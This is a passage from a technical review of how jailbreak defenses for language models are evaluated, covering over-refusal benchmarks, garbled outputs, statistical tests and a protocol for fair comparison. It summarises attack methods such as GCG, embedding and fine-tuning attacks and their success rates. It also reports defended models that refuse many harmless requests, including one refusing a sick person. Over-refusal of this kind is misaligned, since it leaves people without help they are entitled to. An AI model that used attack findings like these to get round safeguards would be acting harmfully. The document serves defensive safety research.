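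Representation-level defenses have no explicit threshold, but their loss weights, learning rates and training data can have a similar effect. Circuit breakers, for example, are trained to preserve a model's representations of certain texts. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of those texts, Llama 3 became more robust but lost some of its general ability.

In this invented example, two teams each publish their defense's attack success rate (ASR) at only one strength. Team A reports 12% and team B reports 6%, so B's defense seems twice as good. The table shows what each team would have found at other strengths.

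| Harmless requests refused | ASR, defense A | ASR, defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% (published) | 12% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 15% | 6% | 6% (published) |

The defenses are equally good, and B's team simply chose a stricter setting.

If only the published points are available, a rough check is to calculate how much random refusals would lower ASR. A model that refuses an extra share $r$ of all requests at random lowers its ASR from $A$ to $(1-r)A$ and raises its over-refusal from $R$ to $R + r(1-R)$. To go from 5% to 15% over-refusal, defense A would need $r = 10.5\%$, which would lower its ASR only from 12% to 10.7%. Random refusals therefore don't explain B's 6%. But a defense can pass this check without being better than its rival, as B does here. A stricter setting refuses the most suspicious requests first, so it lowers ASR more than random refusals would.

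### OR-Bench and WildChat

Zou and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit breakers barely impair models in ordinary use. They measured over-refusal on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

Soon after the models came out, outside researchers tested the Llama 3 version on OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 harmless prompts written to provoke unnecessary refusals. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. They also tested 200 harmless English conversations from WildChat, where refusals rose much less, from 11 (5.5%) to 18 (9%). Both groups found an increase of about four percentage points on WildChat but disagreed about which dataset is the right measure of over-refusal.

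The argument for using WildChat is that it contains real user requests, so its refusal rate estimates how often a typical user would be refused. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models of the time, refused 20% and 18.5% of the same 200 conversations, about twice as often as the model with circuit breakers. Some OR-Bench-style prompts are also unusual enough that refusing them does little harm. For example, few people who ask for help installing software add that they want to do it without breaking the law.

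The argument for OR-Bench is that most WildChat conversations are nowhere near the line between harmless and harmful. The outside researchers read the WildChat refusals and found that many had nothing to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, and some supposed refusals were requests for clarification. On OR-Bench, which does use borderline prompts, the model defended with circuit breakers refused 38.5%, compared with 9% for Opus, 4.5% for Sonnet and 1.5% for GPT-4o. It also refused a request from someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment without breaking the law. Even if such requests are rare, the people who make them need an answer.

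The two results are compatible. If about a tenth of ordinary conversations resembled OR-Bench prompts and the defense affected only those, a rise of 34.5 points on OR-Bench would produce a rise of about 3.5 points on WildChat. WildChat is therefore the better guide to how many extra refusals a typical user would see. Comparing defenses, however, requires a test like OR-Bench, which shows whether a defense has changed which borderline requests the model refuses, because a small change on WildChat can hide a large one on sensitive topics.

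However, over-refusal doesn't explain most of the drop in ASR. Raising the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% at random would take $r = 36\%$, which would reduce Llama 3's average ASR from 38.1% to about 24%. Zou and colleagues measured 3.8%. The defended model also refused harmful requests that contained no obvious trigger words, and some translated into French, so it wasn't only reacting to keywords. It remains unclear how much of the reduction in ASR an undefended model could have achieved by becoming equally strict about suspicious requests.

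Results labeled "OR-Bench" can come from different sets of prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues used the hard subset of 1,320 prompts, and undefended Llama 3 refused 66% of them, compared with 4% on a different set of OR-Bench prompts. A defense's measured effect can also depend on the benchmark. With AnchorRep, Mistral's refusals rose by 4.1 points on the hard subset but fell by 8 points on FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Vicuna's refusals rose on both, by 6.1 points on the hard subset and 12.8 points on FalseReject.

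A defense can also do well on an over-refusal test because its developers trained on it. The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, among the texts on which the model's behavior was meant to stay the same. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the released Llama 3 checkpoint with circuit breakers complied with 85.8% of XSTest prompts, about the same as the undefended model. But it complied with 52.4% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, while the undefended model complied with 92.0%. AnchorRep's training data also include XSTest prompts, so its nearly unchanged XSTest scores are weak evidence that it avoids over-refusal.

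### Losses that multiple-choice tests miss

Most defense papers also report tests of general ability. Many of these are multiple-choice tests, usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. This scoring doesn't require the model to write a full answer, so it can miss a defense that breaks the model's writing.

Simko and colleagues found an extreme case in RepBend's released Llama 3 checkpoint, which had lost much of its mathematical ability. The table gives scores in percent. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has one version with written answers and two with multiple choice.

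| Test | Undefended | RepBend, released |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (written answers) | 75.4 | 49.1 |
| TruthfulQA (written answers) | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, first version) | 36.2 | 41.0 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, second version) | 51.7 | 60.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| HellaSwag (multiple choice) | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Easy (multiple choice) | 81.6 | 81.0 |

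The average of the five multiple-choice scores rose by 2.4 points. A team that ran only those tests could have concluded that RepBend slightly improved the model, even though the model had lost a third of its math score and nearly all of its score on written TruthfulQA answers.

One of the math problems the model got wrong describes a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. The model correctly set up 50 divided by 2, then wrote a string of repeated syllables instead of 25. The problem was harmless, and the model did not refuse it. Simko and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the defense objective, which weakened its general ability.

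Yousefpour and colleagues reported a much smaller loss of capability. They found that RepBend lowered Llama 3's average over eight capability tests, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, from 67.1 to 65.9. A drop of 26 points on one of the eight would lower the average by 3.3 points, more than the 1.2 they reported. Either the loss on GSM8K was smaller in their set-up, or gains on other tests made up for it. An average over many tests is a poor way to detect a severe failure on one or two of them. Their paper does acknowledge that RepBend may produce gibberish in some cases.

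Their overall score has a similar weakness. It is the average of 100 minus the ASR, the compliance rate on harmless prompts, and the capability average, so one point of ASR counts as much as one point of either of the others. Compared with the undefended Llama 3, the released circuit-breaker version has an ASR 26 points lower and a compliance rate on harmless WildJailbreak prompts 40 points lower. Few users would be indifferent between the two models, yet their overall scores are nearly equal, at 75.9 for the defended model and 73.9 for the undefended one.

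Even tests with written answers can miss over-refusal. The released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 refused 38.5% of OR-Bench prompts, yet its scores did not drop on GSM8K or on TruthfulQA with written answers. GSM8K is unlikely to reveal over-refusal because school math problems rarely resemble harmful requests. The evidence for the triplet defense is limited for the same reason. Simko and colleagues show that it kept Llama 3's scores within two points of the original on both tests, but they report no test of over-refusal. They do warn that a defended model may write incoherent text if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

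### Garbled answers to harmless requests

Wertheizer and colleagues introduced the benign garble rate to measure this kind of failure. It is the share of answers to the 1,320 prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset that a detector classifies as gibberish. The detector flags an answer if a small neural network classifies it as gibberish with more than 85% confidence. It also flags an answer if fewer than 8% of the words are common ones such as "the" and "of", if a single token makes up more than a quarter of the text, or if the same ten characters appear at least 15 times. Answers that look like computer code skip the neural network, which might misclassify them as gibberish.

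The table combines the garble and refusal rates on the same prompts, in percent. The "neither" columns are accurate only if no answer counts as both a refusal and gibberish. Wertheizer and colleagues trained all the defended models themselves.

| Defense | Llama 3: refused | Garbled | Neither | Mistral: refused | Garbled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 0 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 0 | 77.9 |
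| Circuit breakers | 17.4 | 77.1 | 5.5 | 19.7 | 22.1 | 58.2 |
| RepBend | 75.2 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 58.0 |
| Triplet | 64.8 | 28.4 | 6.8 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 26.7 |
| AnchorRep | 58.3 | 0 | 41.7 | 26.2 | 0 | 73.8 |

Circuit breakers cut over-refusal on Llama 3 from 66% to 17%, but mostly by turning refusals into nonsense, which doesn't count as a refusal. Only 22.9% of the answers were readable, and about three-quarters of those were refusals, a higher share than without the defense. The triplet defense seems to have left over-refusal on Llama 3 almost unchanged, but it cut the share of prompts that got a readable answer other than a refusal from 34% to about 7%.

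On Mistral, circuit breakers refuse fewer of the prompts than RepBend but garble more answers, so counting only one of these problems makes the two defenses look less alike than they are. Together, the problems affect about 42% of the prompts with either defense. Their ASRs under transferred attacks were also within a point of each other, so the two models are roughly tied on both measures.

A refusal rate can also fall because the model gives more readable answers. When Wertheizer and colleagues changed how they estimated CKA in one version of AnchorRep, refusals on Llama 3 dropped from 67.9% to 1.6%, while the garble rate rose only from 0% to 6.1%, so most of the missing refusals must have become readable answers. We can't distinguish this case from the one with circuit breakers from the refusal rate alone.

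These benign prompts are all borderline, so a garble rate of 77% on them doesn't mean the model garbles 77% of everyday answers. The same circuit-breaker model scored almost as well as the undefended one on MT-Bench, whose questions are mostly ordinary, and it lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. The damage seems to be concentrated on requests that resemble harmful ones, so it barely affects scores on standard capability tests.

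### How far to trust the garble rates

The team that reported these figures had its own defense to promote, devised the measure, and trained the rival models. These are reasons to check both the detector and the comparison, though they don't make the measure wrong.

The published calibration doesn't show how much garbled text the gibberish detector misses. The team ran 100 garbled answers through the full system for judging attacks, and it labeled none of them harmful. But the team had selected those answers with the same detector at the same 85% threshold, so the detector was bound to recognize them. An answer that starts well and then collapses, like the one about the ants, might contain enough normal words to get past it.

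There is better evidence that the detector rarely flags normal text. It flagged no answers from the five undefended models. Wertheizer and colleagues also read the answers it had flagged for rival defenses and found real repetition loops. False alarms therefore probably don't explain the high garble rates, although low rates could be underestimates.

The comparison between defenses is more doubtful. Wertheizer and colleagues recommend using the garble rate to decide when to stop training AnchorRep, and they adjusted its settings until the rate was zero. At one stage, Mistral garbled 30% to 100% of its answers, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter fixed this. The rival defenses were not tuned this way, and their shared training data may have added to the garbling. Changing one setting might also eliminate a garble rate of 28% or 77%.

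The paper's criteria for its "target regime" also favored AnchorRep. To qualify, a defense had to keep the ASR at or below 2%, raise refusals on OR-Bench by no more than 8 points, and produce no garbled answers. On Llama 3, the unlearning method RMU met the first two limits for transferred attacks but had a garble rate of 0.1%, which must be one answer out of 1,320. AnchorRep would have failed the 8-point limit on Vicuna if over-refusal had been measured with FalseReject.

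But released models also produced garbled output. The team measured an even higher garble rate for the released circuit-breaker version of Mistral than for the one it retrained, and the broken math answers came from RepBend's released checkpoint. The evidence supports measuring garbled output in every comparison, but not the particular ranking, especially for the triplet defense, whose retrained Mistral version was clearly defective.

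### Comparing at matched cost

A fair measure of a defense's side effects should count every harmless request that doesn't get a usable answer, whether the model refuses or writes nonsense. One way is to add the refusal and nonsense rates and subtract any overlap. Another is to have a judge decide whether each answer does what the user asked, which covers both problems. The harmless prompts should include both ordinary and borderline requests, and none should come from a collection used to train any of the defenses.

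The next step is to train each defense at several strengths and compare ASRs at the same failure rate on harmless requests. Attacking the extra versions takes more work than training them. If no two versions match exactly, a straight line between neighboring points gives a reasonable estimate. Suppose one version of a defense fails 4% of harmless requests and has an ASR of 14%, while a stricter version fails 12% and has an ASR of 6%. Sending each request to one of the two at random would fail 8% of harmless requests and give an ASR of 10% for an attacker with a single try. If the curves of two defenses cross, neither is better overall, and the choice depends on how much over-refusal the user can accept.

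The original circuit breakers paper makes such a comparison. Zou and colleagues set the threshold of their harmful-activation detector so that it raised about as many false alarms on WildChat as circuit breakers did. On Llama 3, both had a rate of 6.2%. On Mistral, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 3.6% and an average ASR of 14.3%, compared with 3.4% and 11.2% for circuit breakers. The detector did slightly better under embedding attacks, with an ASR of 13.0% compared with 15.7%. This is much more informative than comparing two arbitrary thresholds, but it matches false-alarm rates only on ordinary conversations. The result could change if the two had to refuse equally often on OR-Bench.

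RepBend and circuit breakers happened to match closely on over-refusal and capability in tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, who retrained circuit breakers on Llama 3. Both models complied with 89.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Compliance on XSTest was 84.4% for circuit breakers and 84.1% for RepBend, and their capability averages were within a point of each other. However, the average ASR was 8.6% for circuit breakers and 3.1% for RepBend.

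Almost all of that lead comes from embedding attacks, which succeeded 41.7% of the time against circuit breakers and 3.3% against RepBend. The average success rates across the five sets of attacks that need no access to the weights were 2.9% and 3.0%, respectively. On Llama 3, RepBend therefore offered no advantage against someone who can only send prompts when side effects were matched.

On Mistral, RepBend's lead was larger and extended beyond embedding attacks. Its average ASR was 3.2%, compared with 19.2% for retrained circuit breakers, but it complied with fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts (93.6% compared with 97.6%). If the retrained circuit breakers refused enough prompts at random to match RepBend's compliance rate, their ASR would fall only to about 18%. However, a stricter version of circuit breakers might do much better than random refusals. The released circuit-breaker checkpoint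 had an ASR of 11.7% and complied with 82.0% of the same harmless prompts.

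## How large a difference the tests can detect

With StrongREJECT as the judge, embedding attacks on Llama 3 succeeded on 12 of 41 behaviors against circuit breakers and on 5 against the triplet defense without hard negatives. The triplet defense's lead of 17 percentage points comes from only seven behaviors, each worth 2.4 points, and a different set of 41 could have produced a noticeably different lead.

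### The error on a single rate

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent behaviors yields a harmful answer, the standard error of the ASR is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language-model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that it fails on small tests. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when there are no successes, because the standard error is then zero and the interval suggests certainty.

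Jailbreak tests are often this small. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. For such tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 18% to 44% for circuit breakers (12 successes out of 41) and 5% to 26% for the triplet defense (5 out of 41).

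The triplet defense's best result, no successes in 80 REINFORCE-GCG attacks, is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 4%. A model with a true ASR of $p$ would withstand all 80 attacks with probability $(1-p)^{80}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 3.7%. This calculation assumes that future requests resemble HarmBench's. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be larger because future requests will differ.

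### Comparing defenses on the same behaviors

Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, whatever the defense. If two defenses face the same requests, comparing them one request at a time removes much of this variation. Only the requests where one defense holds and the other fails are evidence of which is better.

Let $b$ be the number of behaviors on which only the first defense fails, and $c$ the number on which only the second does. If the defenses are equally good, each of these $b+c$ behaviors is as likely to count toward $b$ as toward $c$. The exact McNemar test therefore computes the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it is below 0.05.

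The p-value depends on how much the successful attacks overlap, as well as on the totals. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 behaviors against one defense and on 10 against another. If all 10 are among the 20, then $b = 10$, $c = 0$ and $p = 0.002$. If only two of the 10 are among the 20, then $b = 18$, $c = 8$ and $p = 0.08$.

A new defense also has to win on at least six behaviors, even if it loses on none, for the difference to be significant. Five behaviors that all favor one defense give $p = 2/2^5 = 0.06$, and six give 0.03. Six behaviors is 15 percentage points in a test with 41 behaviors and 7.5 in a test with 80. Under ordinary GCG, circuit breakers had an ASR of 2.9%, or about two behaviors, so no other defense could have shown a significant improvement over them in that test.

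*PACE* (2026), a paper on protecting tool-using AI agents, specifies the exact McNemar test for its paired results. Unpaired tests are still common. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of prompt-level defenses, compares totals with a chi-squared test, which ignores any pairing.

### Testing the triplet defense's gains

Simko and colleagues report totals but not the verdict for each behavior, so readers can generally run only an unpaired test. Fisher's exact test is suitable for small counts. For 12 and 5 successes, it gives the probability that 17 successes assigned at random among the 82 results would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5. The table gives two-sided p-values for comparing each version of the triplet defense with circuit breakers on Llama 3.

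| Attack and judge | Circuit breakers | Triplet | p | Triplet with hard negatives | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, StrongREJECT | 12 of 41 | 5 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.007 |
| Embedding, HarmBench | 37 of 41 | 27 | 0.015 | 31 | 0.14 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | 11 of 80 | 0 | 0.0007 | 3 | 0.047 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | 3 of 80 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.0 |

The drop from 11 successes to none is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop from 12 to 2 is fairly convincing, although one more success against the triplet defense would have raised its p-value from 0.007 to 0.02. The drop from 3 to 0 could easily be due to chance.

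When no attack succeeds against one defense, the totals are enough for a paired test, because every success against the other defense is on a behavior where the two differ. This gives $p = 0.001$ for 11 against 0 and 0.25 for 3 against 0, so the conclusions stay the same. Pairing could change the conclusion for 12 against 5. The p-value would be 0.016 if all five behaviors were among the twelve, 0.04 if four were, and 0.14 if none were. A list of the 41 verdicts for each model would show how many overlap.

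Several other differences in the paper are too small to interpret. Under embedding attacks, RepBend beats circuit breakers with the HarmBench judge (30 successful attacks against 37, $p = 0.08$) but loses to them with StrongREJECT (16 against 12, $p \approx 0.5$). On Mistral, the triplet defense leads circuit breakers with StrongREJECT by 14 successful attacks to 17 ($p \approx 0.65$). Even adding the clustering term, the best-supported step in the ablation, gives only $p = 0.12$ under either judge.

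The defended models may have faced ten fewer behaviors in the GCG tests than the undefended model. The paper gives the number of behaviors as 80, so every ASR should be a multiple of 1.25%. The undefended model's 31.25% and 18.75% fit this, at 25 and 15 successes. But the figures for circuit breakers and RepBend, 2.86% and 1.43%, instead match 2 and 1 successes out of 70, and the nonzero figures in the ablation also fit 70. The triplet defense's 0% would fit any number. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the ranking, since GCG barely separates the defenses, but it would prevent a fully paired comparison with the undefended model.

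### How many behaviors would be enough

A team can calculate in advance how many behaviors it needs. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in an unpaired test, it needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

behaviors per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

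| True ASRs | Behaviors per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

Halving the ASR from 10% to 5% would be a worthwhile improvement, but detecting it takes about 430 behaviors, more than the 400 text behaviors in HarmBench. Running REINFORCE-GCG on that many, at two GPU-hours each, would take about 860 GPU-hours per model. With only 80 behaviors, a defense has to lower the true ASR from 15% to below about 3% to have the same chance of a significant result.

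Pairing reduces these numbers. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. With a correlation of 0.5, telling 5% from 10% takes about 230 behaviors instead of 430. Nobody has published this correlation for the defenses compared here, so a team would have to estimate it from a small trial.

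### Behaviors, attack runs and training runs

The choice of behaviors is only one reason why a repeated experiment would give a different ASR. Attacks such as GCG involve random choices, so a second run against the same model may succeed where the first failed. Training is random as well, because it depends on the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter. For $R$ trained copies of a defense, each attacked $K$ times on the same $n$ behaviors, the variance of the average ASR is roughly

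$$\frac{\sigma_{train}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{behavior}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{attack}^2}{nKR}$$

Miller derives the last two terms for a single model. If the chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across behaviors, a second run per behavior would cut the variance of that model's measured ASR by a third, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. The first term shrinks only if the team trains the defense again. Testing ten thousand behaviors would measure the ASR of one set of weights very precisely, but it would not show whether the method usually does that well.

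Repeated attacks on one behavior are also not independent evidence. The six embedding configurations gave 246 results per model, with 17 successes against circuit breakers and 6 against the triplet defense. Treating these results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03, which looks significant, but counting behaviors instead of results gives 0.10. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, calculates its intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each were 5,000 independent trials. If all five seeds always gave the same result for a prompt, the correct standard error would be 2.2 times as large. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

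The transferred attacks on AnchorRep and its rivals have a similar structure, with 100 prompts from each of 19 source models. An ASR of 1.1% on 1,900 independent attacks would have a standard error of 0.24 points. If all the sources used the same 100 requests, and each request either succeeded for every source or failed for every source, the standard error would be about 1 point. The actual error is probably between these two values, and the rival defenses' ASRs are so close that its size matters.

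Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep four times on each of five models, with a different set of 30 harmful prompts each time, and recorded the ASR for each of three groups of attacks. The highest of the three ASRs had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points between training runs, and its largest value in any of the 20 runs was 5%. This is good evidence that AnchorRep doesn't depend on one favorable set of prompts.

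The ranking of defenses has weaker support. The main results come from one training run per model, and the team didn't report repeated runs for the rivals. Apart from RMU on Mistral, the defenses' ASRs under transferred attacks differ by less than two points, about as much as AnchorRep's highest ASR varies from one run to the next. (This comparison is rough, because the total over 1,900 attacks should vary less than the highest of three groups.) The five AnchorRep runs behind the main results were also better than most, with a highest ASR of 1.0% on average, compared with 2.0% for the other 15 runs. Those 15 may have had an advantage, because their training prompts could overlap with the test prompts. One possible explanation for the gap is that the team chose its settings using the first set of prompts, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

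Simko and colleagues report no repeated training, so we can't tell from their figures how much a second triplet model would differ from the first. In metric learning, by contrast, Musgrave and colleagues trained models with each loss ten times, using its best settings. The 95% intervals on the bird photographs were 0.2 to 0.6 points either side of the average. On the product images, with the four networks scored separately, ArcFace's interval was 1.5 points either side, while no other loss's exceeded 0.42. The ArcFace interval implies a standard deviation of about two points between single runs.

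### Choosing among many results

Simko and colleagues kept the most harmful of six results for each behavior in their embedding attacks, which makes gaps between defenses look larger. The triplet defense's lead over circuit breakers is 4.5 points for an average run and 17 points for the most harmful of six, calculated from the same 246 results. If a paper attacked one defense six times per behavior and another three times, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

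Reporting only the configuration with the highest overall ASR for each defense creates another problem, because the highest measured rate tends to overstate the true one. If six configurations each had a true rate of 7% and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate on 41 behaviors would average about 12%. Against circuit breakers, the six configurations averaged 6.9%, and the highest reached 12.2%. The configurations that scored highest may therefore have done so partly by chance, and a team should rerun them on new behaviors before treating them as better attacks.

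Comparing many defenses also makes some look better by chance. Seven models form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally safe, about one pair would still differ significantly by chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found 14 significant differences among 21 pairs without correcting for this. Most of the 14 are probably real, but the uncorrected test doesn't show which ones aren't.

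The Holm correction requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. It multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next smallest by $m-1$, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. *evalci* applies the correction across all pairs of models, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they report.

Of the eight comparisons between the triplet defense and circuit breakers, four have p-values below 0.05, and two of those stay below 0.05 after the correction: the drop from 11 successes to 0 under REINFORCE-GCG (corrected $p = 0.005$) and the drop from 12 to 2 under embedding attacks (corrected $p = 0.046$). These are the two gains reported in the paper's introduction. Adding the four comparisons under ordinary GCG, for twelve tests in total, raises the corrected p-value for embedding attacks to 0.07, while the one for REINFORCE-GCG stays below 0.01.

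## A protocol for fair comparison

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and found that the evidence on jailbreak defenses "does not support a universal ranking", because researchers have tested the defenses with different attacker access and attack budgets. The defenses may still differ greatly in how well they work, but finding out which is best will take new tests under equal conditions. Several groups have proposed rules for such tests.

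### What the existing proposals would fix

Ulurmak and Kurban mainly want better reporting. They ask for one table in every defense paper that reports harmful answers, usefulness, over-refusal, added compute and the exact model version. It would also list the number of attempts and conversation turns allowed, how the team checked its judge, and whether it adapted the attack to the defense. The table would let readers see whether two defenses had faced equal attacks, but reporting alone would not make an unequal comparison fair.

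In an ICML 2026 position paper on unreliable safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues propose ways to make the ASR itself less noisy. They recommend using full datasets, documenting small technical choices, matching attack effort and always measuring over-refusal alongside safety. Seemingly trivial details can matter. For example, Llama 2 7B expects a whitespace token at a certain position, and attack code that mishandled it lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. Beyer and colleagues also had the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges score 5.3 million answers and found that the gap between the judges varied by up to 24% across models. They therefore recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. These rules would make measurements more reliable, but they don't cover how to tune a rival defense.

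Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harmful advice. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A successful prompt is then known to exist, so an attack that doesn't find one is too weak. This would be a good way to check an attack's strength before using it on a defense. But neither test can show whether a defended model's answer would help a criminal, which is what the judges disagree about most for circuit breakers.

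Luo and Han concentrate on attack budgets. Their CASCADE framework has five fairness rules:

- All attackers have the same access to the model.
- Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries.
- These budgets stay the same when a defense is added.
- Defenses that do the most damage to ordinary answers drop out early.
- The final choice weighs safety, usefulness and efficiency together.

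As a control, they also send the plain harmful request as many times as each attack may query the model. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, four attacks that use a language model to write prompts succeeded on 70% to 91% of requests within 80 queries. Repeating the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98%. Some of these successes may be judge errors. On GPT-4o, the best of the four attacks clearly helped, succeeding on 87% of requests compared with 11% for the plain request.

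CASCADE covers only filters and prompt changes around a finished model, so it has no results for representation-level defenses. Luo and Han also chose attacks by their effectiveness on undefended models. They acknowledge this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense, but argue that choosing attacks for each defense could look like cherry-picking and that testing every combination would take too many resources.

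The proposal with the most thorough tuning, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different threat, in which attackers alter an open model, usually by fine-tuning it. The researchers tried 40 settings for every combination of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that merely break the model. Without it, the version of Qwen3 8B rated most harmful under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

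After the malicious attacks, the triplet defense's released Llama 3 checkpoint averaged 0.85 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, the same as the undefended model. Two of the defense's developers, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, are among the paper's authors, so this result did not come from a rival team. Their earlier results involved prompts and embedding attacks, so this one doesn't contradict them.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defenses against a weakened fine-tuning attack, then retuned the attack on the resulting models. Tuning one of the defenses, Booster, lowered the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B. But under the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82. Default settings can therefore make a defense look much worse than it is, and a defense that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a strong one.

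### Eight steps

The protocol below combines these proposals and covers what they leave out. It is for teams that want to show that one training method makes a model safer than another does. They should write down their choices for every step before running the final test.

1. Start every defense from the same base models, at least two of them, and train it on the same texts, so that better data can't pass for a better loss. If a method needs its own data, as circuit breakers do for models that already refuse well, train a second version on those data and report both. Keep the system prompt, chat template, numerical precision and answer length the same throughout.

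2. Test each rival's released checkpoint alongside a retuned version, so that neither a faulty release nor a failed retraining decides the ranking. If the two give very different results, find out why before drawing conclusions. The new defense should have to beat the better one.

3. Give every defense the same number of training runs, such as 20, and publish the results of all of them, because a method tuned 300 times has an unfair advantage over one tuned once. Report the GPU-hours as well, since training times differ widely. It would also help to ask each rival's developers which settings are worth trying.

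4. Choose the settings on behaviors that are not in the test, so that lucky results don't count as robustness. HarmBench's validation set is suitable if none of the defenses trained on similar requests. Ready-made attack prompts can narrow 20 versions down to three, but a strong attack should decide between those three.

5. Tune the attacks to each defense with equal effort and plot success against compute, because an attack with unsuitable settings can make a weak defense look strong. Use at least one attack that follows gradients and one that rewords requests, and include repeated plain requests as a control. Fix the budgets in advance, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend, so that nobody can pick the most flattering point on the curve afterwards. Measure compute as well as the number of answers.

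6. Have two judges score the same saved answers and check both against human labels for every defense, so that gibberish from one defense doesn't count as harmful more often than a refusal from another. The labelers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. If a judge flags only 15 of 300 answers, people can label all 15 and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the others.

7. Compare defenses at the same failure rate on harmless requests, counting both refusals and garbled answers, so that a model can't win by being less useful. For example, a team could accept only settings that raise this rate by at most five percentage points, and apply the limit while choosing settings in step 4. Luo and Han decided against a fixed limit because their measure of usefulness only compares answers with those of another model. A failure rate has a clearer meaning, which makes a limit easier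 to justify. These tests also take little compute, since each request needs only one answer.

8. Train the chosen version of each defense with at least three random seeds and compare the results behavior by behavior, so that neither a lucky training run nor an easy set of requests passes for progress. Publish the verdict for each behavior and correct the p-values for the number of comparisons.

A team that wants to attribute a gain to its new loss should treat the version without that loss as a separate defense, with its own 20 training runs.

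### What it would cost

Comparing four defenses on 300 HarmBench behaviors would take roughly 3,360 GPU-hours at most, or two and a half weeks on eight GPUs. This estimate uses compute figures from Simko and colleagues, who report up to 12 GPU-hours per training run and two per REINFORCE-GCG attack. Tuning each defense with 20 runs would take up to 960 GPU-hours in total, and attacking the chosen versions would take 2,400. Simko and colleagues tested 80 behaviors but mention the larger set of 300 used here. They used about 2,000 GPU-hours for their whole project, and Luo and Han used about 2,200.

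This covers only one trained copy of each defense. The next table adds the remaining work for one base model, assuming three of the defenses have released checkpoints.

| Task | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tune four defenses | 4 × 20 runs × 12 | 960 |
| Attack the chosen versions | 4 × 300 behaviors × 2 | 2,400 |
| Compare three finalists per defense | 4 × 3 × 80 behaviors × 2 | 1,920 |
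| Try four attack settings per defense | 4 × 4 × 20 behaviors × 2 | 640 |
| Train two more copies of each defense | 4 × 2 × 12 | 96 |
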